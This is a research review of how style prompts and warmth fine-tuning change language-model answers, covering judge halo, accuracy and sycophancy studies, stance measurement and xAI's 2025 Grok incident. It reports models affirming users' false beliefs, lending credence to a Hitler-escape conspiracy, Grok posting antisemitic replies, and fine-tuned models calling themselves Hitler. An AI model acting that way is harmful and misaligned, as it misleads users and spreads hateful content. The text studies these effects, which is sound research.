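| Gemma 4 31B | friendly → professional: 16% | impartial → professional: 55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | friendly → professional: 23% | expert → efficient: 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | friendly → professional: 22% | professional → friendly: 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | empathetic → outgoing: 67% | professional → empathetic: 46% |
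| Llama-3.1-8B | curious → informative: 34% | professional → friendly: 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | friendly → professional: 15% | professional → friendly: 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | friendly → professional: 9% | professional → friendly: 37% |

The most robust result is that "friendly" made answers less professional. This was the top side effect in casual conversation for six of the eight models, and it was large in all six. Side effects on task requests were much weaker, and only the two Qwen models had one that was more than 5 percentage points from 50%. In GPT-5-mini, "professional" had seemed to make these answers more empathetic, but it made them slightly less empathetic on new messages.

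Some effects also shrank. In Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, friendly answers won 13% of comparisons on professionalism with the original messages and 23% with the new ones. Its expert answers rose from 34% to 45% on efficiency. Effects often shrink when researchers retest the most extreme results from a large set, but the new task requests also came from a different pool, which may have contributed.

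Larger models were no better at avoiding these effects. The bigger Qwen and Gemma models lost more professionalism under "friendly" than the smaller ones. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) found that size did help with a related problem, following graded requests for one trait when the prompt also sets a second. Adding the second trait lowered the score for following the first request from 0.86 to 0.39 in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, but only from 0.94 to 0.88 in one with 12 billion. A larger model may be better at handling two named traits without being better at leaving unnamed traits unchanged.

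### What changes in the text

Cho and colleagues compared 500 pairs of friendly and neutral answers from Gemma 4 E4B to see what might have influenced the judge's choices. The judge had picked the friendly answer as friendlier in 95.8% of the pairs and the neutral answer as more professional in 87.0%. GPT-OSS-120B then listed the adjectives, punctuation and content that appeared in only one answer of each pair.

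The friendly answers added words such as "wonderful", "great", "exciting" and "lovely". In 62.0% of pairs, only the friendly answer had an exclamation mark. This was true of 66.9% of pairs where the friendly answer lost on professionalism but only 29.2% of those where it won. The friendly answers also had more social content, such as expressing concern, telling the user to take care, offering more help or asking what happened.

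For example, a user tells Qwen3.5-9B, "The teacher should give us more time to complete this assignment." The neutral and friendly answers both agree completely. The neutral answer says the deadline is too tight for such a complex project and mentions the need for thorough research. The friendly answer says that everyone is rushing and feeling stressed, and that extra time "would make a huge difference for everyone in the class!" The judge found the second answer friendlier and the first more professional.

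Both answers take the same stance and are equally ready to side with a user who has given no reasons. But one appeals to the quality of the work and the other to the students' feelings. None of the thirteen traits would directly measure this change in argument, because none concerns agreement, accuracy or the reasons for a position. "Impartial" comes closest to measuring stance.

The word "expert" changed content more. Gemma's expert answers to task requests added causes, alternatives, risks and caveats, along with adjectives such as "complex", "robust" and "crucial". The judge found them less efficient than the neutral answers in 66.4% of pairs. The figure was only 52% to 56% for tasks that left little room for additions, such as answering a question about a passage or editing a text. On the other eight topics, it was 62% to 80%, and the expert answers added more content. This suggests the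 additions make the answer seem less efficient, perhaps because they make the part the user needs harder to find.

These comparisons can't prove what caused the judge's verdicts, because an answer with an exclamation mark usually differs from the neutral one in other ways too. To isolate the effect of the exclamation marks, an experimenter could remove them, leave everything else unchanged and ask the judge again.

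### Side effects that run in one direction

Two traits can affect each other in different ways. Asking for "helpful" answers also made them more outgoing, but asking for "outgoing" answers made them less helpful. This may be because a helpful answer often ends by offering more help, which sounds outgoing, while an outgoing answer uses some of its limited length for small talk.

An asymmetry between two traits may not hold under a different experimental setup. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, an earlier version of the same study, "efficient" reduced the win rate on expertise to 34.6%, while "expert" raised the win rate on efficiency to 66.0%. But that version didn't control length, and efficient answers were usually shorter than neutral ones. It also used a different judge and only three models. In the later version, "expert" instead made Gemma 4 E4B's answers less efficient. The model,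 the judge and the treatment of length had all changed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

### Is the change in the text or in the judge?

Anyone can count the exclamation marks in an answer, but the "less professional" rating depends on the judge. The judge might associate cheerfulness with unprofessional behaviour when human readers don't. Or the rating might result from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the scores for specific traits. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reported that even GPT-4 confused aspects of writing quality that it should have scored separately.

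*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in twelve models that graded 2,377 student essays. Asking for each sub-score separately, instead of all at once, halved the halo. The study found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders. Cho and colleagues already ask about one trait at a time, which should help, but if their judge behaves like these models, some halo will remain. Halo also does not easily explain the asymmetry between "helpful" and "outgoing", because a judge that merely confused the two traits would tend to move their scores in the same direction whichever one the prompt requested.

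Another problem is that the prompt doesn't define the traits. The judge just has to pick the "more professional" response, for example. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had model judges mark answers as right or wrong. More detailed prompts made the judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching to another judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Leniency matters less for Cho and colleagues' judge, which has to choose one of two answers, but another model could still apply "professional" differently.

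Their check with GPT-5.5 makes this less likely, although both judges are OpenAI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges made so many of the same mistakes that they provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Two judges with that much overlap would provide as much as about 1.4 independent judges, by the same formula.

Human ratings provide a more independent test. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 58 people talk to a chatbot whose prompt set its warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised the chatbot's warmth rating by 2.83 points on a seven-point scale, and its competence rating by 0.40. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised the competence rating by 2.97 and the warmth rating by 0.86.

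So people notice unrequested changes too. The effect of competence on warmth was about twice as large as the effect of warmth on competence. This doesn't contradict the finding that friendly answers seem less professional, because someone can seem competent without being formal. But the participants may have been subject to a halo effect themselves, so we can't fully separate changes in the text from changes in the reader's impression using their ratings.

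The best way to separate the traits is to score each one on different answers. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) wrote separate test questions for each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, narcissism and punitiveness, and replaced questions that brought out the wrong trait. They then strengthened one trait at a time, using a system prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured all 24. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (a median ratio of 0.27), and the ratio was similar for all four methods.

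A cheerful phrase in one answer can't affect a judge's score for an answer to a different question, so this is strong evidence that the models' behaviour changes. It isn't conclusive, because a manner that persists across all the answers could still influence the judge. Most of the traits are also dispositions rather than styles, so the one-quarter figure may not apply to a word like "friendly".

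Hunter and colleagues also tested whether the changes were persona-like. In fine-tuned models, the side effects had only a modest rank correlation (0.32) with those predicted from human psychology. Some differed sharply from these predictions. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests but less caring towards users.

Hunter and colleagues also found that models changed in some of the same ways regardless of which trait they targeted. This points to a gap in Cho and colleagues' design. Their neutral prompt contains no style request, so if a trait moves the same way under all thirteen adjectives, the cause might be the presence of a style request rather than the specific adjective. An extra control prompt with an irrelevant adjective, such as "Please be punctual in your response", would help to distinguish these two causes.

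### Beyond the first reply

Cho and colleagues tested only the first reply in each conversation, and many of their casual messages are odd things to say to a chatbot, such as "Excuse me. Is this seat taken?" To answer, the model has to play a stranger in a public place, where it isn't clear what a professional answer would be. The effects in casual conversation were large, but for these reasons they may be smaller when somebody asks a friendly customer-service bot about a refund.

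In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations, in which GPT-5.2 agents talked to each other for ten turns. There were 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. The prompt asked one agent for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated that agent's Big Five traits. The style affected the ratings even when the prompt didn't mention personality, with substantial effects on conscientiousness and agreeableness. The patterns were broadly similar in both languages.

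Side effects also occur after the first reply and in languages other than English. They depend on the situation; for example, an agent playing a salesperson or a customer seemed more conscientious and less open than one that was just chatting. The judge rated each dialogue as a whole, so the results don't show whether a style's effect grew or faded from turn to turn. No people took part in the conversations. A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed closely with the first on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less on agreeableness (0.50), one of the two traits that style affected most.

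## Does a warmer style make answers less accurate or more agreeable?

Fine-tuning a language model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to accept a user's mistakes. Asking for strong warmth in a prompt has had smaller and more mixed effects, and asking for ordinary friendliness has barely reduced accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from 2024 models.

Measuring accuracy takes questions with known answers, which Cho and colleagues' comparisons didn't use.

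### Training models on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound like the user's closest friend, with more empathy, reassurance and informal language. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that it had.

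They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Warmth, as measured by SocioT, rose mostly in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

The test questions came from four sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a set from the MASK benchmark covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. The models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o graded them against known correct and incorrect answers.

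Some questions came with a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. A sad user might write, "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Some messages also included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The original and warm models received identical messages, so differences between their answers can't come from the user's tone.

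On questions with nothing added, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9). The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

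In one example, the question was whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. The warm version of Mistral-Small opened with an invitation to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea. The harm comes from treating a conspiracy theory as a serious possibility, not from the friendly opening itself.

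### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The article's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, helps explain the difference by listing each model's accuracy in 18 conditions, averaged over the four question sets. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points in just over a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B.

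The largest drop was in Qwen-32B, whose accuracy fell 27.5 points, from 76.8% to 49.3%, when a sad user also stated a false belief. GPT-4o lost only 6.9 points in the same condition and 4.1 on plain questions. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.43 points is a better guide to the effect on plain questions.

The models varied widely around that average. On plain questions, Llama-8B lost 0.3 points of accuracy and Mistral-Small lost 15.1. Three of the five models lost more accuracy with sad users than on plain questions, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less.

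The evidence that warm models are more sycophantic also varies more across models than the averages suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, but the warm models would have made some of those errors without the user stating the belief. A better test is whether the gap in errors between warm and original models widens when the user adds a false belief to a plain question. The gap widened for Llama-8B, GPT-4o and Qwen-32B, but narrowed slightly for Llama-70B and Mistral-Small.

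### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They first tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. A general loss of ability therefore can't explain the errors in the other four models.

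Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training hadn't generally weakened their safeguards. Refusals of medical questions may have contributed a little to the Llama results, because most error rates excluded refusals. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version refused 50, so the warm model attempted several hundred questions that the original had skipped. Even if it got all of these wrong, they would have raised its error rate on medical questions by no more than about 4 points. GPT-4o's refusals barely changed.

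Answer length explains little of the effect of warmth. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for original answers, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But after adjusting for length, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points.

The strongest control was to train three of the models on "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and condition, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations is unlikely to have been harmful in itself. The control also helps address the concern that GPT-4o introduced mistakes when it made the replies warmer. The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so many such mistakes would have carried over.

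Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies also differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Training a model to be direct might improve its accuracy enough to hide some damage caused by the fine-tuning. A cleaner comparison would use the original replies without rewriting them.

### Training on the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion weights each on it. One version of the data had the original replies, another had warm rewrites, and a third had "adaptive" rewrites. The adaptive rewrites were direct for factual questions, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm for emotional ones.

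Training on the original replies often lowered accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA in both cases. On TriviaQA, it lost 2 points with the original replies and 6 with the warm ones, but a DeepSeek model lost 14 with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is "distribution shift", meaning that the long chat conversations used in training differ too much from the short factual and reasoning questions in the tests.

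That explains their own results well, but it fits Ibrahim and colleagues' results less well. If the mismatch had caused the losses there, cold training on the same conversations should have caused them too. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, which could make a model forget more of what it knew.

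Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. In the earlier study, too, warm training had little effect on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. A model might pick the right option from a list but still soften or blur the answer when it writes to a worried user.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Training on warm answers to these examples changed scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points in any of the three models. This is good evidence that a model can learn a warm style without losing much factual knowledge.

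Their results on MASK look worse for warmth. In their version of this test, a prompt pressures the model to assert something false, for example by requesting an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The score depends partly on whether the model contradicts its stated beliefs. After warm training on the smaller dataset, honesty fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. Adaptive training on the same questions gave higher scores than warm training, with 42% in Llama, 51% in Qwen3 and 62% in DeepSeek.

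The test has only 125 prompts, and the adaptive data included firm corrections of mistaken users, so the comparison involves more than tone. But the result fits Ibrahim and colleagues' view that the damage from warmth is selective. The warm models could still answer trivia questions but were less likely to stick to correct answers under pressure.

### Asking for warmth in a prompt

The closest test of a style parameter is the condition in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt instead of training them. The prompt instructed each model to communicate as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", listed eleven ways to show warmth and closeness, and ended with an instruction to change only the communication style.

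The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. In the published article, the largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when the user stated a false belief. The preprint's averages over the four question sets better reflect the typical effect. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unmodified model.

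| Model and treatment | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, warm prompt | +4.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-70B, warm training | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| Llama-70B, cold training | +7.1 | +4.4 | +5.9 | +4.2 |
| Qwen-32B, warm prompt | −4.1 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −10.3 |
| Qwen-32B, warm training | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
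| Qwen-32B, cold training | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The warm prompt made Llama-70B more accurate on plain questions. None of this model's averages show a loss near 12 points, so that figure must describe an extreme case, perhaps on a single question set. Qwen-32B lost accuracy in every condition in the table, most of all when the user was wrong.

Accuracy and agreeableness can also change independently. Adding a false belief to a plain question lowered Llama-70B's accuracy by 6.4 points without the warm prompt and by 10.4 points with it. For Qwen-32B, the drop grew from 3.8 to 9.0 points. Both models became easier to mislead, even though one of them got better at answering plain questions.

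Warm training increased this effect less than the prompt did in both models, and not at all in Llama-70B. These comparisons are differences between averages, without a significance test, so the difference between prompting and training could be noise. But they suggest that a developer who checks a warm prompt only on ordinary questions could miss its main side effect.

The prompt was also much stronger than a typical style setting. It included instructions to validate users' feelings and to offer gentle comfort with difficult information, which could easily lead a model not to contradict a sad user. Cho and colleagues' prompt, "Please be friendly in your response", has no comparable instructions.

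### From friendly to very warm

Shi and colleagues tested a range of prompts, from one that banned emotional language to one that made emotional connection the highest priority. They also included Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt, which they call "global warmth", and three prompts that asked for warmth only in some situations. They ran all eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

The table gives results for five of the prompts, with GPT-4o-mini first in each cell and Llama second. The first four columns show the percentage of correct answers. "Agrees with user" is the percentage of opinion questions on which the model chose the user's view, and empathy is a model judge's score from 1 to 5 for answers to counselling questions.

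| Prompt | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Agrees with user | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 91.5 / 39.0 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 82.0 / 74.3 | 75.6 / 55.0 | 93.1 / 96.3 | 3.7 / 3.5 |
| Friendly | 89.6 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 69.2 | 82.7 / 74.4 | 76.2 / 56.0 | 91.8 / 94.6 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Global warmth | 84.6 / 64.6 | 62.0 / 69.2 | 80.9 / 57.9 | 73.2 / 42.6 | 92.4 / 95.0 | 4.3 / 4.7 |
| Selective empathy | 90.4 / 35.6 | 74.6 / 69.6 | 83.3 / 79.5 | 76.2 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 89.0 | 3.3 / 3.6 |
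| Accuracy first | 88.6 / 45.3 | 73.0 / 68.0 | 85.3 / 79.9 | 76.6 / 58.6 | 89.0 / 77.2 | 3.8 / 3.8 |

The friendly prompt most resembles an everyday style setting. Its instructions call for accurate answers in a "polite, approachable tone" and suggest an occasional "Happy to help". It raised the empathy score slightly and lowered accuracy in only one of the four accuracy columns, by 1.9 points on mathematics in GPT-4o-mini.

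Global warmth had much larger effects, but they depended on the model and the task. Llama's mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped a small model to organise its reasoning. But its score on TruthfulQA fell by 16.4 points, and its accuracy on a medical reasoning test halved from 43.4% to 21.7%. Although the paper defends empathy, these two drops are some of the strongest evidence that a very warm prompt can reduce accuracy, at least in a small model.

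Some of these losses may come from the scoring. GPT-4o-mini lost 11.2 points on TriviaQA under global warmth, but that test accepts only an exact match, so a chatty answer can contain the right fact and still be marked wrong. The minimal prompt also included the instruction to "focus on accuracy", and its absence from the global warmth prompt could explain part of the difference.

### Warmth only when it is useful

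The "selective empathy" prompt told the model to be direct on factual questions and to briefly acknowledge the user's feelings on emotional ones. It avoided nearly all the accuracy losses that global warmth had caused in the two models. Llama was more accurate on TruthfulQA and MedQA with this prompt than with the minimal one.

However, the prompt made GPT-4o-mini's answers to counselling questions less empathetic than they were under the minimal prompt. The model apparently applied the instruction "Do not add unnecessary warmth" too widely, though it was meant only for factual questions. The prompt also told the model to correct wrong assumptions and never to sacrifice accuracy for warmth, so the accuracy gains could come from those instructions rather than from using warmth selectively.

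None of the prompts came close to stopping the models from agreeing with users. With the selective empathy prompt, GPT-4o-mini still chose the user's view 91.3% of the time and Llama 89.0%. The "accuracy first" prompt worked best. It put correctness above tone and explicitly told the model not to agree with wrong claims, but GPT-4o-mini still agreed 89.0% of the time and Llama 77.2%.

Global warmth slightly reduced agreement compared with the minimal prompt. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that warmth increases sycophancy, because both models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time under the minimal prompt, which left little room for an increase.

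The questions also differed. Each described a person with certain views on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model then chose an answer. Most of the questions have no agreed correct answer, so they test conformity, which Han and colleagues' "agreeable" persona also barely affected. A warm prompt may do more to stop a model correcting a user's factual errors than to change which opinions it endorses.

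### Do measures of sycophancy penalise warmth itself?

If a test counts kind words as sycophancy, a warm model will fail it even if its answers are honest. Ibrahim and colleagues' main test doesn't have this problem, because the judge marked an answer correct if any part of it gave the right information. A model could sympathise with the user at length and still pass by correcting their mistake.

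Other tests are more likely to mistake warmth for sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) examined ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores replies to requests for personal advice. Its validation measure counts acknowledging the user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. To test this measure, they had a model write 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other sided with the user.

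ELEPHANT's validation score flagged all of the sound replies and 96% of the sycophantic ones, so it was measuring the warmth that both kinds shared. Another ELEPHANT score, which detects whether a reply accepts the user's framing of the problem, did much better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the sycophantic ones. But when the researchers varied the delivery, it flagged between 70% and 96% of replies that had reached the right conclusion.

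They then wrote 200 replies that offered no sympathy and only gave orders and challenged the user's assumptions. These replies scored very well on ELEPHANT, with only 2.5% flagged for validation. A developer who relied on such a score could make a chatbot colder and believe it had become more honest.

FIGS, their own benchmark, gives each conversation two separate scores. The sycophancy score measures whether the model's judgments follow the evidence. The "calibrated validation" score measures whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. If a user says that people humiliated them for believing the earth is flat, a model can pass both by acknowledging that the humiliation was painful and explaining that the earth is round. The cold replies rarely failed on sycophancy (6.5%) but often failed on validation (56.5%).

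These scores also come from a model judge, so they can be wrong. On conversations held back for testing, the judge agreed moderately well with human labels, scoring 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 50 pairs are also an easy test because the sycophantic replies were blatant, such as one that told a parent, "You are an incredible parent".

People can also mix up warmth and sycophancy when they rate chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The resulting eight-item questionnaire has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

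The overall sycophancy score correlated with how empathetic the chatbot seemed, at 0.32 in one study and 0.24 in the next. The correlation was highest for excitement (0.45 in both studies) and close to zero for obsequiousness. So readers didn't see flattery as empathy, but an enthusiastic chatbot could get a higher sycophancy score without agreeing with anything false.

Excitement was also the weakest sign of sycophancy. In two studies, Rehani and colleagues instructed some chatbots to flatter and agree with the user and others to challenge the user. In the first study, the groups differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but by only 0.46 on excitement. Researchers testing whether a warm setting makes a model sycophantic should therefore report the three parts separately.

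A high score on the agreement items doesn't mean the chatbot was wrong to agree. The items cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed or questioned assumptions, so supporting a user who is right also raises the score. The correlation with empathy also doesn't show that warmth causes agreement. The researchers varied how much the chatbots agreed and flattered, so people may perceive an agreeable chatbot as more empathetic.

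### Which results apply to newer models?

Ibrahim and colleagues' five models and the two in Shi and colleagues' prompt experiments all date from 2024. The 7.43-point increase in errors, the effect of sadness and the results for warm prompts therefore come from models about two years old. Shi and colleagues' training experiments include two models from 2025, but both are small.

FIGS covers eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them received a prompt that simply asked for more warmth, so it doesn't repeat the warmth experiment, but it does show that sycophancy has persisted. When a simulated user kept pushing for a preferred answer, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of scenarios. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so single-question tests probably miss many of them.

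In the 2026 results, all eight models became less sycophantic when a system prompt told them to prioritise accuracy, but they also became less warm, failing more often to acknowledge the user's feelings. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, so some of that coldness was requested. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore tried a three-sentence accuracy prompt on four models, and validation failures still rose in three of them. They rose in two models even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

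A model can resist pressure without being cold. Under the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6-Astra had almost the same rate of sycophancy failures (26.2% and 27.4%), but Grok failed on validation in 26.4% of scenarios and GPT-6-Astra in only 0.9%. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried, without increasing validation failures. They had tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well in other kinds of conversation.

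## Does a change of tone change the positions a model takes?

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the requested tone and then scores a model's positions on policy questions. The available evidence comes from experiments that change something close to tone, such as a persona or the wording of the user's question, and from a well-known failure of xAI's chatbot Grok. This evidence suggests that such changes can make a model switch sides, but more often affect how strongly it states a view or whether it states one at all.

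### How researchers score a position

In a forced-choice test, the model picks an answer from a list, such as a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This format makes models easy to compare, but it affects the result, and few people talk to a chatbot that way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing how a model has to answer can change whom it blames in a dilemma, even with no new moral evidence. The verdicts were least stable in cases that were already close.

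In an open-text test, the model answers freely and a judge scores the answer. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, used three judge models, which placed each answer on a scale from 1 (entirely on one side) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (entirely on the other). The score for a group of answers, leaving out refusals, is:

lean = average score − 3

A lean of 0 can mean that every answer was neutral, or that half the answers took one side and half took the other. Researchers also need to report how many answers fall on each side.

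Neutral answers also complicate measures of consistency. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asked models about the same issues in several wordings. Qwen2.5-14B's answers agreed across wordings 56.5% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions and 54.2% afterward. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, however, agreement rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. The trained version contradicted itself less but gave neutral answers more often.

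A single answer per question isn't enough to establish a model's position, because the model samples its words at random and small changes in the question's wording can change the answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. They used three paraphrases of each question and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Mistral-7B reversed its stance between paraphrases on 11 of the issues. Majority voting makes the result steadier, but it can hide a real effect. If a style setting raised the chance of a favourable answer from 75% to 95%, the majority answer would usually stay the same.

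A model's default position is different from its willingness to argue a side on request. In Chalkidis's study, GPT 5.4 mini had a lean of −1.98 on climate change when users asked for a text urging action and +1.00 when they asked for one arguing the other side. When users with the same two slants asked for its opinion, the leans were −1.04 and −0.14. The requested texts mostly show that the model follows instructions. *IssueBench* (2025), a large set of realistic writing requests, treats failure to write the requested side as a separate kind of bias and finds it more often on issues where the model has a strong default stance.

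The wording of a question meant to be neutral can still make a model's answers lean to one side. Chalkidis compared two kinds of prompts: templates with a phrase inserted, and prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real messages as examples. For neutral information requests about climate change, the lean was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with generated prompts. The inserted phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which GPT 5.4 mini apparently took to imply that the problem is severe. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts.

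This would be a problem for a style experiment even if every setting used the same question. At −1.63, the model has little room to become more one-sided, so a blunt setting might seem to have no effect. A gentle setting might seem to moderate the model's views when it only softens the response to a leading question.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI updated the software behind Grok's account on the social network X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. The bot soon began posting antisemitic replies, praise for Hitler and Nazi references, sometimes without being asked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At one point it called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

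xAI said that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. To find out which ones mattered, it ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see whether a behaviour persists. It blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) also reproduces:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
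- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

All three instructions affect how Grok sounds, but none only sets a tone, and only the second mentions tone. The first allows Grok to offend a politically defined group. The second is to reflect the context as well as the tone, and in a thread of extremist posts the context includes extremist opinions. The third, to be human and engaging, is the most like an ordinary style setting.

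xAI's explanation puts much of the blame on mirroring. It said the instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread, and singled out the instruction to follow the user's tone and context. It also said that the wish to be engaging could lead Grok to express unethical or controversial opinions. That is closer to a style request changing an attitude, but xAI's statement gives no results for the individual instructions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any one of them would have been enough.

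*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok was also instructed, at about the same time, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. These instructions concern evidence and opinion. xAI did not name them as causes, but they could have made the other instructions more harmful.

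So the incident is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can drastically change a model's positions without new training, but weak evidence that tone can. A better test would try all eight combinations of the three instructions on the same threads, with and without extremist posts. If "keep it engaging" alone produced extremist opinions in ordinary threads, that would be much stronger evidence that tone can change a model's positions.

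This test might give a different result on a newer Grok. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

A model can copy a user's hostile tone without producing hostile content. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's public conversations, includes one in which a user swears at and insults Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. Grok swears too, but explains that heat acts on the muscle proteins. The user expressed no political opinion that Grok could copy, so this example doesn't show how Grok would respond in an extremist thread.

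### Experiments that change the instructions

The closest thing to a direct test is *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which tested the effect of a prompt asking for humour on specially fine-tuned models. The models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases with no system prompt and in 69% with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" On a separate set of questions, they gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 11% of the time without a prompt and between 3% and 19% of the time with various prompts, with no clear pattern.

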